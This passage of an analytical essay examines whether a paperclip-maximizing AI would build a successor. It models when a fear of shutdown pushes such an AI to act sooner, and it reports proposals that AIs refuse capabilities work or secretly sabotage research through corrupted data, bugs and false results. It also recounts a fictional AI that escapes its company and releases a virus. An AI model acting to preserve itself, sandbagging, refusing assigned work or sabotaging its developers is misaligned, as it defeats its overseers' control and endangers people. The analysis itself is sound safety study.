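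Salib found the same pattern among people and the models of 2024. Most people can follow the argument that AI is dangerous, few can improve the best AI systems, and nobody has solved alignment. GPT-4 could explain the danger, including the danger to other AIs, but did not seem very good at machine learning research. He therefore predicted that AI progress would level off for a time at roughly human ability, at least if the choice were up to AIs.

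He also argues that in most of the dangerous orderings, people could probably solve alignment themselves. If AIs can align successors before they can improve themselves, that would suggest alignment is the easier problem. Since people can already improve AI, they ought to be able to solve alignment soon, and could then make sure that AIs shared human goals in the first place.

This argument works only if alignment is about as hard for AIs as it is for people, which might not be true. A paperclip maximizer with a short, explicit goal could find it easy to build a successor that shares the goal, before people knew how to give an AI their own goals. Caution would also restrain the wrong AIs, since one with values as complicated as ours would hesitate to improve itself while the paperclip maximizer went ahead.

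Salib's account of training suggests that an AI like that is unlikely to exist, because even an AI trained on the simplest objective function can end up with a tangle of goals it can't read. That seems right for AIs built the current way, but the argument is weaker for an AI that has found another way to build its successors.

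## Would a paperclip AI take the risk anyway, and are people safe if it does not?

Even if Gans is right that a paperclip AI could never be sure an AI it built would be loyal, it might still build one. The LessWrong post that objects to his VoxEU column compares the AI's possible losses and gains. If it keeps working in the factory, it makes a few paperclips. If it builds a far more powerful AI that also wants paperclips, the two could make an astronomical number. An AI that cares only about the number of paperclips would accept a large risk of failure for that.

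### One chance in a billion

Say that the AI will make k paperclips if it holds back, N if it builds an offspring that proves loyal, and none if the offspring turns on it. If p is the chance of loyalty, building the offspring yields pN paperclips on average. An AI that values every paperclip equally therefore builds it when

p > k/N.

If holding back would yield 1 million paperclips and a loyal offspring would yield 10¹⁵, the risk is worth taking whenever the chance of loyalty is better than one in a billion. Any chance at all is enough if holding back would yield nothing, as Gans's model seems to imply for an AI too weak to protect its wire.

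Gans avoids this result only because his model treats the outcome as certain. The offspring in Proposition 3 wants only power, so it is certain to keep everything, and p is zero. In *Can a superintelligence self-regulate and not destroy us?*, he went to the other extreme and required the paperclip AI to be completely certain of keeping control. For an AI that values every paperclip equally, that requirement would be right only if k were almost as large as N, so that the AI had almost nothing to gain. An AI that had designed its offspring carefully would probably be somewhere in between, with good reason to think the design might work but no proof.

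The objection doesn't require an AI to act on odds of a billion to one, which a real agent might not do because an estimate that small is mostly guesswork. An AI about as good at alignment as today's human researchers might put its chance of success at one in ten, which is 100 million times the chance it needs.

The odds that the offspring is loyal matter much less to people than to the AI. A loyal offspring turns everything into paperclips, and a disloyal one, the LessWrong post suggests, would resemble a staple maximizer, so people would lose everything either way.

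The post also points out that a paperclip AI can't leave the job to somebody else. People who think they may have solved alignment can ask others to check their work, or wait for others to finish, because most people want roughly similar things. Nobody else wants a universe full of paperclips, so if this AI never builds a superintelligence to make them, no one will.

### Waiting for better odds

An AI with one chance in ten of success could wait and study alignment until its chances improved, which is what Salib expects.

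But waiting has its own risk, because people might switch the AI off in the meantime. Suppose that waiting would raise the chance of loyalty from p to q, and that the AI has a chance d of still being able to build the offspring at the end of the wait. The few paperclips it makes while waiting hardly matter beside N. Waiting then yields dqN paperclips on average and acting now yields pN, so the AI acts now when

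p > dq.

Let p be 0.1 and q be 0.9. If the AI has a 50 per cent chance of surviving the wait, dq is 0.45, which is more than p, so it waits. If it has only a 5 per cent chance, dq is 0.045, which is less than p, so it acts now. It is indifferent when d is one ninth, or about 11 per cent.

To raise its chance of success from 0.1 to 0.9, the AI would wait only if its chance of surviving the wait were above one ninth. If people have a 10 per cent chance of shutting it down in any given year, it would wait up to almost 21 years. If the yearly chance is 50 per cent, it would wait only about three years.

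Real AIs may not have even three years. *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, a forum post written largely for near-future AIs to read, argues that companies will throw each model away as soon as they have a better one. An AI that expected this would have a poor chance of surviving even a short wait. So a threat to shut down a dangerous AI could make it act sooner, as could the appearance of a rival. (This applies only to an AI that is already able to build an offspring and that people have failed to stop.)

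The delay could still be useful. Salib hopes that people would use it to solve alignment themselves, and they would have a fair chance if they were about as good at it as the AIs. But they might not know that the AI was waiting, or for how long.

### Goals that make an AI more careful

So far, the AI has valued its trillionth paperclip as much as its first. Gans's model allows other attitudes, because he assumes only that extra resources never make the AI worse off. These attitudes don't affect his proof, which contains no uncertainty, but they matter greatly when the AI faces a gamble. The table shows the chance of loyalty that an AI would need before taking the gamble if holding back yielded 1 million paperclips and a loyal offspring yielded 10¹⁵.

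| Value the AI places on n paperclips | Chance of loyalty it needs |
|---|---|
| n | More than 1 in 1 billion |
| √n | More than about 1 in 32,000 |
| log₁₀(1 + n) | More than about 40 per cent |

With the square root, the AI is risk-averse but still gambles on a very small chance of success. With the logarithm, each tenfold increase is worth about the same, so going from nothing to a million paperclips is worth six steps, and going from there to 10¹⁵ is worth only nine more. That AI takes the gamble only if its chance of success is at least six in fifteen.

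An AI with a limited goal would be even more careful. Suppose it wants exactly a million paperclips and is 99.9999 per cent sure of having them if it doesn't build an offspring, and that a disloyal offspring would destroy them. Building one could then improve its chances only if the offspring were more than 99.9999 per cent certain to be loyal, so Gans's demand for complete certainty is almost right for this AI.

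Gans doesn't make this point. The modest AI might still keep checking its work, as Bostrom argued, but it would be foolish to risk its paperclips by creating a powerful AI when that could raise its chance of success by only one in a million. Gans's conclusion fits this AI better than the insatiable one he set out to address.

Even the modest AI is careful only while it expects to finish the order. If the engineer were about to close the factory, leaving the AI a 5 per cent chance of finishing, it would build any offspring with a better chance.

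An AI must also act on its own estimate of p, which may be wrong. If many AIs face the same choice, the first to act will tend to be those that most overestimate their chances. A commenter on *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* made this point about AIs' first attempts at serious misbehaviour, and called it a winner's curse, the term for winning an auction by overvaluing the prize. Another commenter noted that training rewards AIs for believing whatever keeps their research moving, such as the belief that current alignment techniques will probably work on a successor. Such an AI might believe it had a 90 per cent chance of success when it had almost none.

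### Would AIs hold back together?

An AI that would rather wait has to consider whether other AIs will wait too. Salib recognises the danger of a race. American companies justify going ahead partly by saying that competitors in China would continue if they stopped, and he thinks the argument has some merit.

He expects AIs to be better than people at avoiding such races. They might show each other their code, which would reveal their plans if the others could understand it. Exact copies of an AI might predict one another. There might also be very few AIs, whereas probably several dozen human-run laboratories could make breakthroughs. The first AI able to improve itself would have no others to coordinate with.

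Salib also suggests that this race may be a stag hunt, in which each party is happy to hold back as long as it trusts the others to do the same. The AIs would then need only reassurance, which is easier to arrange than the enforcement they would need in a prisoner's dilemma, where each party does better by racing whatever the others do.

The stag hunt fits AIs that mainly want to survive, but not a paperclip AI that values every paperclip equally, because such an AI wants to build an offspring at some point even if every other AI holds back. If the others promised to hold back, waiting would be safer, so it might well join a pact, but it would leave as soon as it thought its chances were good enough.

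Commenters on the forum post disagree about whether AIs would hold back. One expects them to race for the same reason people do, since an AI that refuses to build its successor may assume that another company's AI will build one anyway. Another replies that people race partly because they are unsure whether the danger is real, and that more capable AIs should settle the question faster. A third thinks that an AI with a lead of a few months could improve itself carefully and still stay ahead. If so, an AI might improve itself fast enough to win and safely enough to protect its own goals, but still with disastrous results for people.

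There is little evidence to settle this. One commenter describes a tabletop exercise in which all the AIs were misaligned and basically refused to build superintelligences because they doubted they could control them. People play the AIs in such exercises, so the result mainly suggests that Salib's reasoning comes naturally to people imagining themselves as an AI.

The forum post concedes that companies could retrain or punish a model that refused to work on its successor. One commenter adds that they could also use control techniques to stop such a model from deliberately doing bad work.

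Salib imagines AIs going much further than refusal. They could corrupt researchers' data, add bugs to their code, damage their hardware, or produce false results that led to dead ends. They would have their own reason to do this, because people are likely to stop running obsolete models. Salib thinks such sabotage might save people from destroying themselves with superintelligence. But AIs that could secretly hold back the world's laboratories would already have a lot of power over people, which Gans's argument was supposed to rule out.

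### Is a powerless AI harmless?

Gans concludes that if the paperclip AI never builds an AI to gain power, AIs will get all their resources through voluntary trade, and "humans cannot be made worse off" by the existence of a paperclip AI. This assumes that an AI has no power unless it builds a powerful AI, and that voluntary trade hurts nobody.

A story in Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* challenges the first of these assumptions. An AI called Sable does not know how to make itself much smarter while keeping its goals, so for a time it doesn't try, much as Gans and Salib would predict. It still escapes from the company that built it, acquires money, gets people to work for it and releases an engineered virus, and only later becomes a superintelligence. Because the story is fiction, it can't show how likely any of this is, but it gives a coherent account of an AI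 that has the fear of successors Gans describes and still destroys humanity.

The companion site to If Anyone Builds It warns that once an AI can safely change itself, it will fix whatever it regards as a flaw. If engineers had managed to give it some concern for people, it might see that concern as a flaw and remove it.

Trade can also hurt people who take no part in it. Suppose a power station sells its 100 units of electricity a day to 100 households, one each, for $1 a unit. No household can afford more than $2. A paperclip AI that earns money by writing software then offers $3 a unit for 60 units. The power station's owner, the AI and the AI's customers are all better off. Nobody has stolen anything, but 60 households have no electricity.

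Economists call this a pecuniary externality, a harm to others that works through prices. They usually worry about it less than about pollution, because the winners gain more than the losers lose. Here the owner gains $120 a day by selling to the AI, and could pay each of the 60 households $2, the most that electricity was worth to any of them, without being worse off. But voluntary trade does not require the owner to pay the households anything.

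Gans's result could make the problem worse. He expects the paperclip AI to switch on research AIs freely, since they pose no threat to it. As they found ways to make paperclips from wood, plastic and eventually almost anything, the AI would start bidding for those materials too, and it would never have enough. People who owned what it was bidding for could become rich, but people who lived on wages might not be able to keep up with prices, especially if AIs did the same work for less. Gans mentions proposals to stop AIs from owning property, but a ban would not help much if the engineer could bid on the AI's behalf.

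### People who don't wait for the AI to decide

Gans warned in the VoxEU column that people who create AIs to acquire power may be a greater threat than the paperclip maximizer. This fits awkwardly with his main argument, because by his definition those people also have a control problem and could lose everything to the AI they switch on. If that risk restrains a paperclip AI, it should restrain them too.

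In his blog post, Gans assumes that no AI would take the risk, but that some person would switch on a dangerous AI regardless. The assumption about people is surely the safer one. People disagree about the odds, and some would gamble a comfortable life for the chance to rule the world. A dictator losing a war may have little chance of surviving long enough to try a safer method. But if many AIs existed, with different goals and different estimates of the odds, one of them might well gamble for similar reasons.

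Most people who build more capable AIs are trying to make a better product, not to conquer anything, and they already use AIs to do it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much this speeds up the work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks on the study. Its staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on performance, computing power and staffing, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

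METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI, and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the following year.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. METR relied heavily on evidence that outsiders can't check, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

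Anthropic showed no sign in October 2026 of the plateau that Salib predicted. But he expected a plateau only if AIs got what they wanted, and they do not choose what Anthropic works on. He also warned that people could waste the pause by pushing ahead themselves. So METR's findings don't refute his view of what an AI would want. But they suggest that what an AI wants matters less than he hoped, because models that can explain the danger of a more capable successor are helping to build one.

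His prediction will face a better test if AIs start to direct the research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Benjamin Todd, who expects Claude to be leading Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027. Todd's forecast is a crude extrapolation, but it puts the test months away. An AI in that position could at least argue for a pause, but its developers could overrule it or train its successor not to object.

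Gans has since studied the companies' side of the problem. In a 2025 paper on governance in *Management Science*, he explains why an organisation set up by safety-minded funders could not minimise the harm, even if safe products were possible. Once a for-profit firm has released an unrestricted product, luring users away from it would be prohibitively expensive, so the organisation's existence does not stop the firm from developing the product. In the 2017 paper, the paperclip AI leaves the dangerous AI switched off because it foresees losing everything, whereas the firm in the 2025 model goes ahead because it expects that nobody will compete its product away.
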